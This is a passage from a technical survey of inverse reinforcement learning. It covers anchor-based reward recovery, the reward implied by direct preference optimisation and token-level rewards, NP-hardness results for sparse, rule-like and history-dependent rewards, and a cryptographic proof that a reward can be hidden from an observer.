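2. Start with $\hat Q = 0$. For each recorded transition, compute the target $\hat u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma\sum_{a'}\mu(a' \mid s')\hat Q(s',a')$.
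3. Fit a new $\hat Q$ to these targets by regression, recompute the targets and repeat.
4. Output $\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\mu(a' \mid s)\hat Q(s,a') + g(s)$.

With exact probabilities and enough rounds, this gives the same answer as the linear system for an anchor. For the 80% expert with *stay* as the anchor, $\hat Q$ converges to −3.22 for staying in A and −0.45 for switching out of it. The difference is 2.77, the reward found earlier. The regressions replace matrix inversion, so nobody has to list the states or estimate the transition probabilities.

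Van der Laan and colleagues bound the error of the recovered reward by a sum of the classifier's and the regressions' errors, multiplied by a factor that grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. If the rarest action has probability $p$, the classifier's part also grows like $1/\sqrt p$, which is another factor of 10 for $p = 0.01$. The expert's data must cover the states and actions that $\mu$ visits, and the regression model must be able to represent the regression targets in every round, at least approximately.

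The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that learns mainly from the transitions where the expert took the anchor action. With 200 runs and a rare anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 runs and a common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. With 40 actions to choose from, which made the anchor rarer, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. These were simulations with a known true reward. Even with 2,500 runs, the correlation between the true and estimated rewards was only 0.73 for both methods.

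In a further experiment, the known average reward came from a second data set that recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. Averaging these rewards gives $g$ for the expert's own policy. With 20 actions and 5,000 runs in the second data set, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action. Data of this kind might exist in medicine, for example, where records of outcomes under standard care could supply the average.

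### One loss for the whole problem

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) combines the two stages in one training objective for $Q$. The first term, the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, determines $Q$ up to the usual constant in each state. The second term, the squared Bellman error at the anchor actions, fixes these constants.

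The Bellman error is hard to estimate because the data show only one next state for each transition. If an action leads with equal chance to states worth 0 and 4, its average next value is 2, but every observation differs from that by 2. Squaring the observed errors therefore penalises even the correct $Q$. Kang and colleagues train a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the average next value, and use it to subtract the excess. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates two steps and then computes the reward:

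1. Adjust $\zeta$ to bring $\zeta(s,a)$ closer to $V_Q(s')$ on a batch of transitions.
2. Adjust $Q$ to reduce the negative log-likelihood plus, at anchor actions, the squared one-step error minus $\gamma^2\big(V_Q(s') - \zeta(s,a)\big)^2$.
3. After many rounds, output $\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$.

The objective is not convex, so the convergence proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A function $f$ with minimum $f^*$ satisfies it if, for some $c > 0$,

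$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2 \ge c\,\big(f(\theta) - f^*\big).$$

Under this condition, the function must be at its minimum wherever its gradient is zero. The $uv$ network violates the condition at $u = v = 0$. Kang and colleagues prove that the condition holds, with high probability, for sufficiently wide smooth networks. Kang adds in a lecture note that the weights must stay near their starting values during training, much as in Zhang and colleagues' result. If the network can also represent the true $Q$, the error after $T$ steps on $N$ transitions is of order $N^{-1/2} + T^{-1/4}$ in the best case, so halving the $T^{-1/4}$ term takes 16 times as many steps.

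The tests used a version of the bus-engine problem in which the maintenance cost equals the mileage, measured on a scale from 1 to 20, and a new engine costs 5. With 1,000 runs, the recovered reward was off by 0.52% on average. Rust's original method, which was given the correct linear form and the transition probabilities, was off by 0.71%. IQ-Learn was off by 113%, and behavioural cloning by 72%.

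These averages mostly reflect low mileages, because the manager usually replaced the engine early. The data contained no case of maintenance at mileage 10, where the true reward was −10 and GLADIUS estimated −9.36. Rust's method came closer, at −10.12, because a correct formula extends to unseen states better than a flexible network does.

Adding 100 irrelevant variables to the state raised GLADIUS's error to 11%, which is low for a problem with more than $10^{130}$ states. The convergence theorem does not explain this success, because it assumes the network has at least as many weights as there are distinct state-action pairs in the training data. The training data in that experiment had tens of thousands of distinct states, but the network had only two hidden layers of ten units each.

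Both methods avoid the nested search, but they still require fitting a network to labelled examples, which can be hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of just three threshold units can fit a given set of examples. GenPQR's error bound takes the quality of the classifier and the regressions as given, and the proof for GLADIUS assumes networks wide enough to avoid bad stationary points, so neither result shows that recovering a neural reward is easy in the worst case.

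The practical gain is still large, because standard tools for classification and regression work well on many real problems. An observer can also use held-out data to check the classifier's predictions, but not the anchor.

### The formula behind direct preference optimisation

Language models provide a case in which the whole problem takes one step. The state is a prompt $x$, the action is a complete answer $y$, and nothing follows. Developers often start from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and look for a new model $\pi$ that earns more reward without moving too far from it. For each prompt, they maximise

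$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

The second term penalises departures from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, a measure of difference that is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

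$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

This is the soft-optimal formula with no future value and with the reference model in place of uniform choice. The unknown value of the state is now $\beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z$ directly is infeasible because it sums over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

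Rafael Rafailov and colleagues avoided $Z$ in 2023 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. They assume that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards. Both rewards contain the same prompt term, so it cancels:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

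Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the probability of an answer from 0.3 to 0.6. Its reward is $0.1\log 2 = 0.069$ plus the prompt term. If the probability of a second answer has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, its reward is −0.069 plus the same term. The rewards differ by 0.139, so the model predicts that people prefer the first answer 53% of the time.

DPO adjusts the language model until such predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. It doesn't require a separate reward network or solving a forward problem, though the loss is still non-convex in the model's weights. The data are judgements of answers, not an expert's behaviour. The formula gives the reward for which the trained model itself is optimal, but it can't compare answers to different prompts because the reward includes an unknown term that differs between prompts.

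### Rewards for single tokens

One can also treat each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, and transitions are deterministic because choosing a token simply appends it. Without discounting, the same derivation gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s) - V(s').$$

Adding this up over the tokens of an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the value of the prompt, which equals the earlier $\beta\log Z(x)$. Suppose the answer with probability 0.6 consists of two tokens, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.8 under the trained model and 0.5 and 0.6 under the reference model. The logarithmic terms are 0.041 and 0.029, which add up to the same 0.069 before rounding. Each token's reward remains uncertain, because the unknown value after the first token could shift any amount from one token to the other.

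Rewards of this form can also generalise poorly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares them with explicit reward models, which add a small output layer to a language model and train it to score answers. The implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens in an answer. The mathematics of a training step shows why, if only the model's output layer changes. When training favours one answer, the effect on another answer depends on products of the form

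$$(e_a - \pi)\cdot(e_b - \pi'),$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ mark the tokens in the two answers and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the model's predictions at those points. Suppose two synonyms each have probability 1/2. The product is +0.5 if both answers use the same word and −0.5 if they use different ones. In similar contexts, rewarding one wording can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase.

### Reading a reward from ordinary training

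A 2025 paper proposed a way to derive a reward from a language model without preference data. The model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proposal treats the training text as nearly optimal expert behaviour and the logits as soft action values. The Bellman equation then gives a reward for each token, which the survey calls endogenous. *LC-ERD* (2026) presents a proof based on similar reasoning. The 2025 paper reported that judging answers with this reward worked better than prompting models to act as judges, and could work better than using reward models trained for the purpose.

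*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a related approach that changes the training itself. It adapts IQ-Learn to language models and reports better combinations of task performance and diversity than ordinary likelihood training. The version that learns only from recorded text, without generating new samples, gave much of the benefit. The extracted rewards also correlated with measures of performance.

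The mathematical equivalence is less informative than it may seem, because the trivial reward $\log\pi(a \mid s)$ fits any policy with positive probabilities. Even a model trained on poor text has one. The claim that the reward is worth pursuing depends on the assumption that the text came from near-optimal experts.

The logits also contain an arbitrary constant in each state. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12 and 10, so likelihood training favours neither pair. But the second pair makes the value of the state 10 higher, which lowers the reward for the previous token by 10 and raises the reward for the next token by 10. This is potential shaping again, and behavioural cloning left the same constants undetermined in the bus-engine test.

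For a complete answer, the constants cancel except at the prompt, and the total reward is the log-probability of the answer plus a prompt term. For a given prompt, the reward therefore ranks answers by their probability under the model. If a common misconception has probability 0.6 and the correct answer 0.2, the misconception's reward is 1.1 higher. Length also affects the reward. If every token has probability 1/2, a ten-token answer has a log-probability of −6.9 and a twenty-token answer has −13.9, regardless of content.

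GLADIUS could determine the constants, and its deterministic version needs only one network, but it would require the true reward of at least one token in every context. Language has no obvious source for these rewards comparable to the price of an engine, which a bus company can look up.

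## Which sparse or rule-like rewards make the problem hard?

A neural network can represent almost any reward, but an observer may want one simple enough to describe in a sentence. Such a reward might be non-zero in only a few states, change rarely or follow a short rule. Simplicity is also a natural way to choose among the many rewards that fit the observed behavior. But requiring it can make the computation much harder, because simple rewards rarely form a convex set. For example, the average of two rewards with one non-zero entry each usually has two non-zero entries.

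### The fewest non-zero entries

For an optimal expert and a state-only reward, Ng and Russell's condition is a set of linear inequalities. If the observer already knows which states may have a non-zero reward, a linear programme can quickly find values that satisfy the inequalities. The difficulty lies in choosing those states. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to choose 10 out of 100.

Balas Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the sparsest solution to a system of linear equations is NP-hard, even approximately. Ng and Russell's inequalities have a special form, so this doesn't settle the matter for IRL. The question there is whether some state-only reward with at most $k$ non-zero entries makes each of the expert's choices strictly better than the alternatives. This is also NP-hard, by a short translation from set cover, which asks whether $k$ of $M$ given sets together contain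 every element of a list. The translation builds an environment with three parts:

- For each set, there is a room that the agent can never leave.
- There are $M+1$ blank rooms, which the agent can't leave either.
- For each element, there is a corridor. The expert's action there leads at random to one of the rooms whose sets contain the element. Each of the other $M+1$ actions leads to a different blank room.

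If $k$ sets cover every element, a reward of 1 in their rooms and 0 elsewhere makes the expert's action strictly best in every corridor. Conversely, suppose a reward with at most $k \le M$ non-zero entries makes the expert's action strictly best in every corridor. At least one blank room then has a reward of zero. In each corridor, the expert's action must beat the action leading to that room, so it must lead to at least one room with a positive reward. The sets belonging to these positive-reward rooms cover every element, and there are at most $k$ of them.

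The smallest number of non-zero rewards therefore equals the size of the smallest set cover. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that it is NP-hard to approximate set cover on $n$ elements within a factor of $(1-\varepsilon)\ln n$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The same limit applies here, where $n$ is the number of corridors.

The usual substitute is to minimise the sum of the absolute rewards, as in Ng and Russell's size penalty. This is a linear programme, but it can miss the sparsest answer. Take three rooms and three sets, each containing a different pair of rooms. Rewards in two rooms are enough. But if the average reward after the expert's action must exceed that of every blank room by 1, the smallest total is 3, with a reward of 1 in all three rooms, while using only two rooms requires a reward of 2 in each, for a total of 4.

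### Rewards that rarely change

Some sparsity problems are easy. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a soft-optimal expert with a deadline after $T$ steps, whose reward may change from one step to the next. At temperature 1, the reward formula becomes

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu_{t+1}(s'), \qquad \nu_T = 0.$$

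Any choice of $\nu_0, \dots, \nu_{T-1}$ gives rewards that fit. The observer wants the choice with the fewest switches, so as many of the differences $r_{t+1} - r_t$ as possible should be zero. An algorithm that works backward finds it exactly:

1. Start at the deadline and find the longest final interval that one constant reward can explain.
2. Record a switch at the start of this interval, and use the values $\nu$ found there as the end values for the interval before it.
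3. Extend that interval backward as far as possible, and repeat until reaching the first step.

Testing an interval means checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution. Bisection finds each switch with about $\log T$ tests, so the whole calculation takes polynomial time.

In the two-state example, suppose the expert chooses B with probability 0.8 from both states at one step, and with probability 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B at the next. If the reward stayed constant, only a change in the difference in future value between B and A could change the log-odds of choosing B, and it would shift them equally in both states. Here they change only in A, so the reward must have switched.

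The greedy choice is optimal for two reasons. A constant reward that explains an interval also explains every shorter interval inside it. And whether such a reward exists does not depend on the values at the end of the interval. If those values change by $\phi(s)$, the observer can add $\phi$ to $\nu$ at every step and $\phi(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\phi(s')$ to the reward at every step. The formula still holds, and the reward is still constant. (The published proof changes only the last step's reward, which would introduce a switch, but with this correction the theorem stands.)

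Any other answer that fits needs at least as many switches as the algorithm's. Its last switch can't come earlier than the algorithm's, because the algorithm made the final interval as long as possible. Its next switch back can't come earlier either, or one constant reward would explain an interval that the algorithm had ruled out. The same argument applies to every switch before that. The argument relies on the intervals following one another in time, so it doesn't work for set cover, where sets can overlap in any pattern.

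Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid with 50 steps and five switches at random times. The table shows averages over ten reward functions. The agreement score measures how closely the recovered intervals match the true ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random division.

| Data | Switches found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 | 1.00 |
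| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

When the algorithm works from recorded runs, it allows each log-probability to vary within a margin of error, and each test becomes a linear program. If the runs are spread evenly over the 25 states, the margin for an action with probability 0.2 is about 0.14 with 200,000 runs and about 0.02 with 8,000,000. Each switch in the experiment raised the rewards by random amounts of at most 0.1 to 0.4, so a margin of 0.14 can hide many switches, and the algorithm then returns a simpler explanation than the true one. The computation is easy, but the method needs far more data than most observers of people or animals could collect.

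### A few unknown features

An observer may instead suspect that the changing reward is a weighted sum of a few unknown features. Write $r_t = U\alpha_t$, where the columns of $U$ are the features and $\alpha_t$ contains their weights at step $t$. The problem is not convex because $U$ and $\alpha_t$ are both unknown and are multiplied together. Shehab and colleagues avoid the product by making the rewards for all $T$ steps the columns of one matrix. The rank of this matrix is the smallest number of features that can produce the rewards, so the task is to minimise the rank subject to the linear equations above.

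Rank minimisation under linear constraints is NP-hard in general because it includes the problem of finding the sparsest solution to a system of linear equations. This follows because the rank of a diagonal matrix is its number of non-zero entries. Shehab and colleagues don't prove that their version, which has more specific constraints, is NP-hard. They minimise the nuclear norm instead of the rank. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is a convex substitute for rank, as the sum of absolute values is for the number of non-zero entries. They don't prove that this method always finds the fewest features.

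In the test, the true reward combined a feature for being at home with one for being at a water source, and the weights drifted randomly. After an adjustment that used the true features to choose among equivalent descriptions, the recovered features and weights closely resembled the true ones. The test then used the rewards to predict behaviour on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky cells that hold the agent in place 80% of the time. The scores are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

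| Policy used for prediction | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Optimal for the reward from an earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for a constant maximum-entropy reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| The expert's policy from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward did best on both grids, although the grids are small and all the methods learned from the exact policy. On the grid with barriers, both competing methods predicted worse than the expert's old policy. The constant reward used the true features but could not represent the changes over time.

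### Hidden constraints

A known reward combined with unknown constraints on the expert can also explain behaviour simply. For example, a driver who wants to arrive quickly may stay below a speed limit that the observer's model leaves out. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) infer such constraints, each of which forbids a state, an action or a feature, in environments with deterministic transitions. They assume the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with the forbidden trajectories left out.

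Forbidding trajectories that the expert never took makes the observed ones more probable. If the number of constraints is unlimited, the best explanation trivially forbids everything absent from the data. With a limit of $k$ constraints, the problem is to decide whether some set within that limit permits every demonstration and rules out trajectories whose total probability in the unconstrained model is at least $q$.

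Scobee and Sastry compare choosing constraints to maximum coverage, the NP-hard problem of picking $k$ sets that together contain as many elements as possible. They don't give a formal reduction, but a problem with a single decision is enough for one. The agent chooses among options with equal reward, one for each element, and each set becomes a feature shared by the options for its elements. The expert always picks an extra option with no features. Forbidding a feature removes every option that has it, so the best $k$ constraints solve maximum coverage. Forbidding a single option is never better than forbidding one of its features.

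Their greedy algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the probability that a trajectory breaks each candidate constraint at least once.
2. Discard the candidates that some demonstration breaks.
3. Add the remaining candidate with the highest probability, and update the model.
4. Stop when the improvement in fit falls below a chosen threshold.

After $i$ rounds, the greedy constraints rule out at least $1 - (1 - 1/i)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ constraints would. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and approaches 63% as $i$ grows. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better constant than 63% for maximum coverage unless P equals NP, so the same holds here. The guarantee does not extend to the likelihood. If the best constraints rule out 99% of the probability and the greedy ones only 63%, each demonstration is 37 times less probable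 under the greedy constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another greedy version that penalizes the number of constraints instead of fixing a limit.

On a simulated 9 by 9 grid, the algorithm found constraints on a feature, an action and several states from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm located the obstacle, but marked only some of the blocked cells and added three false constraints. It can find a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, so one careless step by a volunteer can hide part of an obstacle.

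### Rewards that depend on history

Some tasks have a short rule that no function of the current state and action can express, such as "bring coffee to the office" when the state doesn't record whether the agent has picked up the coffee. A reward machine adds the missing memory. It has a few nodes, moves between them when certain events occur, and gives a reward on each move. This makes it a Mealy machine, an automaton with outputs on its moves. The coffee task needs only two nodes, one for having the coffee and one for not having it.

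Suppose the observer has sequences of events together with the reward after each event. A machine that remembers the entire history always fits this data, so the problem is to decide whether a machine with at most $k$ nodes also fits. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) states that this problem is NP-complete. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that a closely related problem is hard. Later authors often cite his proof for automata that only accept or reject a sequence, but Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, point out that Gold studied Mealy machines. Each record in his problem shows only the output after the last event, so the case with a reward after every event needs its own proof.

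*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a short reduction by Zhang that covers such complete records. It starts from graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network so that linked points differ. In a version for reward machines, each record has two events. The first names a point and always earns 0, and the second names a link attached to that point. The reward after the second event is 1 for one end of the link and 0 for the other. A machine that fits the records must therefore be in different nodes after the names of two linked points, and a machine with $k$ nodes can fit them if and only if $k$ colours are enough.

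Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-complete for a single recorded run with only two possible events and two possible rewards. For several runs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest machine's size, however large the power, unless P equals NP. It is not known whether this also holds for a single run. The problem becomes easy if the records distinguish all the nodes of the true machine in a suitable way.

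The method in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* finds the smallest machine exactly. It translates the question for a given $k$ into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy the formula. It increases $k$ until the solver succeeds. This can take exponential time, but modern solvers handle many large formulas.

In IRL, the observer sees the expert's behaviour but not the rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) also uses a SAT solver. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, the reward machine must be in a different node after each. Each such pair of histories adds a constraint to the SAT formula. The method takes the policy for all histories up to some length, along with a maximum number of nodes, and finds a machine that reproduces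 this part of the policy. That machine may still be wrong about longer histories. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends the approach to an observer who doesn't know which states count as which events. The hardness proofs above assume recorded rewards, but the colouring argument also works for a soft-optimal expert if the expert's action probabilities after the second event take the place of the reward.

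### Combinations of goals

A reward can be a combination of goals, such as getting coffee, avoiding the stairs and leaving before five. With $k$ yes-or-no goals there are $2^k$ combinations. Psychologists have studied how to infer the combination from behavior because people seem to infer each other's goals within moments. In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some combination of goals has a probability of at least $q$, given the observed states and actions.

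The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", is true. Each variable becomes a goal and each clause becomes an action, which the agent takes exactly when its goals make the clause true. The observer sees the agent take every action, so only goals that make every clause true can explain the behaviour. This rule is optimal if taking an action gives a reward of 1 when its clause is true and 0 otherwise, and declining always gives 1/2.

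The proof needs a small repair because, if the puzzle has no solution, the observations are impossible and probabilities conditional on them are undefined. Using the joint probability of the goals and the observations avoids this. All wrong combinations have probability zero, so finding any combination whose probability is within a fixed factor of the highest would solve the puzzle. Such an approximation is therefore impossible in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

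The problem is nevertheless fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the exponential part of the running time depends only on certain quantities, and the computation is fast when these are small. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) lists which sets of quantities suffice, taken from *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013). The problem is tractable when there are few goals and each has few possible values. With ten yes-or-no goals, a program can check all 1,024 combinations, but with 50 there are about $10^{15}$. The problem is also tractable when each goal has few possible values and one combination of values is much more probable than the rest. Limiting only the number of observed actions, the number of actions available at each step and the number of values per goal does not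 make it tractable, even when all three are limited together.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes that most studies of goal inference assume a small, fixed set of possible goals. Their success therefore does little to explain how people or machines find the right goal among a vast number of combinations.

### Choices in whole numbers

The methods for linear programmes in earlier sections assume that the expert can vary its choice continuously. A company that decides which warehouses to open must choose whole numbers. Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, study an expert who maximises $d \cdot x$ subject to linear inequalities, where some entries of $x$ must be integers. The observer knows the inequalities, the choice $x^0$ and a rough estimate $c$ of the objective. The aim is to find the closest objective to $c$ that makes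 $x^0$ optimal, so $d$ must satisfy

$$d \cdot x \le d \cdot x^0 \quad \text{for every permitted } x.$$

These constraints are linear in $d$, but there can be exponentially many. Bulut and Ralphs classify three questions about the distance from $c$ to the nearest fitting objective:

- Is the distance at most $\delta$? This is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly.
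- Is the distance at least $\delta$? This is NP-complete.
- Is the distance exactly $\delta$? This is complete for DP, a class of questions that combine one from NP with one from coNP.

Checking that an objective fits requires comparing $x^0$ with every alternative, which is as hard as solving the forward problem, so a fitting objective is not a short proof that the distance is at most $\delta$. If the distance is more than $\delta$, there is a short proof. It is a list of at most $n+1$ permitted choices, where $n$ is the number of entries in $x$, such that for every objective within $\delta$ of $c$, at least one choice on the list is better than $x^0$.

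The hardness proof for the first question sets $\delta$ to zero, so the problem is to decide whether $c$ itself fits the target $x^0$. This target may violate the expert's constraints, whereas an observed choice would satisfy them. For yes-or-no decisions, one can ensure that the target satisfies the constraints by adding a fallback option with a known value to the forward problem and letting $x^0$ be that option. The fallback is optimal exactly when no other choice has a higher value, and checking this is coNP-hard. Therefore, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest distance within any fixed factor, because it would have to detect when the distance is zero.

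If the forward problem is easy for every linear objective, so is the inverse. Ravindra Ahuja and James Orlin proved this in 2001 for distances measured by the sum or the maximum of the absolute changes. For harder problems, Bulut and Ralphs describe a cutting-plane algorithm that finds the objective closest to $c$ satisfying the constraints collected so far, then solves the forward problem for that objective. If the solution beats $x^0$, the algorithm adds the corresponding constraint and repeats. Otherwise, the current objective is the exact answer. Stopping early gives a lower bound on the distance and an objective under which $x^0$ is at least as good as every alternative generated so far, though other alternatives may still beat $x^0$.

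## How hard is it when the environment is a program or partly hidden?

Sparse and rule-like rewards can make the inverse problem NP-hard even in a small environment. The environment alone can also make it hard, even if the observer knows all but one bit of the reward. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal, notes that typical IRL algorithms assume a finite-state Markov environment. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can still be impractical, because a short program with 40 true-or-false variables can have about a trillion states. A method that takes $n^3$ steps for $n$ states would then need about $10^{36}$ steps.

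### What stays easy when a program describes the environment

Suppose the observer has one program that simulates the environment and another that computes the expert's action probabilities in any state. The imitation reward is still trivial to compute, because a third program can run the expert's program and compare actions. The logarithmic rewards for soft-optimal experts are just as easy to evaluate, one state at a time.

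Even the formula with an anchor action still works. The observer cannot feasibly solve for its value function $\nu$ in all trillion states, but can estimate $\nu$ in any one state by starting the simulator there, repeating the anchor action and averaging the discounted totals of the anchor's reward minus $\lambda \log \pi_0$. Suppose the temperature is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, the anchor's reward is 0, and the expert always takes the anchor with probability at least 0.01. Each total then lies between 0 and 46, so 10,000 runs of about 100 steps give a standard error of at most 0.23, however many states there are.

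For an optimal expert, however, even checking a proposed reward becomes coNP-hard, for the same reason as in whole-number choices with a fallback option. Suppose the expert can either take a sure option or try to satisfy a logical formula for twice the reward. If it takes the sure option, the proposed reward fits exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. With a table of states, the same check takes one linear system and some comparisons.

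In practice, observers rarely have the expert's program. They have records of what the expert did, and these can be useless.

### A reward hidden by encryption

Vanessa Kosoy proved this in *IRL is hard* for an environment in which everyone computes in polynomial time. The construction uses public-key encryption. Anyone with the public key $b$ can encrypt a message $x$ as $e(x,b)$, but decrypting it requires a private key. Messages and encryptions are strings of $n$ bits, and every such string is the encryption of exactly one message. Cryptographers call such a scheme a trapdoor permutation, and RSA is the best-known candidate.

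There are four participants:

- The Teacher is the expert, and its reward depends on a secret bit $\alpha$, which it knows.
- The Student watches a polynomial number of episodes and then takes the Teacher's place. It knows the rules, but to begin with it considers $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ equally likely.
- The Gamemaster runs the environment and also knows $\alpha$.
- The Adversary, which one can treat as part of the environment, tries to minimise the Teacher's reward.

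The dot product $t \cdot x$ of two strings is 1 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. An episode runs as follows:

1. The Gamemaster generates two random key pairs and publishes the public keys $b_1$ and $b_2$.
2. The Adversary privately sends the Gamemaster a string $s$ of $2n$ bits, a bit $g$, and a number $h$ that is 1 or 2. These are guesses about what the Teacher will do.
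3. The Teacher publishes two strings, $y_1$ and $y_2$.
4. The Gamemaster decrypts them to get $x_1$ and $x_2$ and draws a random bit $\beta$. If $\beta = 0$, it picks random strings $t_1$ and $t_2$ for which both dot products $t_1 \cdot x_1$ and $t_2 \cdot x_2$ equal $1-\alpha$. If $\beta = 1$, it picks them so that the two dot products differ. It publishes $t_1$ and $t_2$.
5. The Teacher publishes a string $x$ and a number $i$, which is 1 or 2.
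6. The Gamemaster publishes the Adversary's guesses.

The Teacher's reward is the sum of three terms, in which $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise:

$$r_1 = \mathbf{1}\{e(x,b_i) = y_i\}\,\big(1 + \mathbf{1}\{t_i \cdot x = \alpha\}\big),$$

$$r_2 = -\mathbf{1}\{s \cdot (y_1y_2) = g\}, \qquad r_3 = -\mathbf{1}\{t_i \cdot x \ne \alpha\}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = h\}.$$

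The term $r_1$ gives a reward of 1 if the Teacher opens one of the two encrypted messages by publishing the original, and another 1 if the dot product for that message equals $\alpha$. The other two terms penalize predictability.

The Teacher's best strategy is to choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ at random and publish their encryptions. After step 4, it computes both dot products and opens a message whose dot product equals $\alpha$. If neither dot product equals $\alpha$, it opens one of the two messages at random.

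The reward $r_1$ is 2 when $\beta = 1$, because one of the two dot products equals $\alpha$, and 1 when $\beta = 0$, because neither does, so it averages 3/2. The strings $y_1$ and $y_2$ are random, so the Adversary guesses their parity correctly half the time, and $r_2$ averages −1/2. The last fine applies only when $\beta = 0$ and the Adversary has guessed which message the Teacher would open, which happens a quarter of the time. The total is $3/2 - 1/2 - 1/4 = 3/4$, and no polynomial-time strategy does noticeably better.

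### What the Student can see

The table shows the dot products that result from the Teacher's play.

| Secret bit | Random bit | Opened message | Unopened message |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | $\beta = 0$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\alpha = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | $\beta = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 0 |

The Student can compute only the dot product for the opened message, which is 1 exactly when $\alpha = \beta$. Since $\beta$ is a fresh coin toss in every episode, the dot product is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever $\alpha$ is, so watching more episodes doesn't help.

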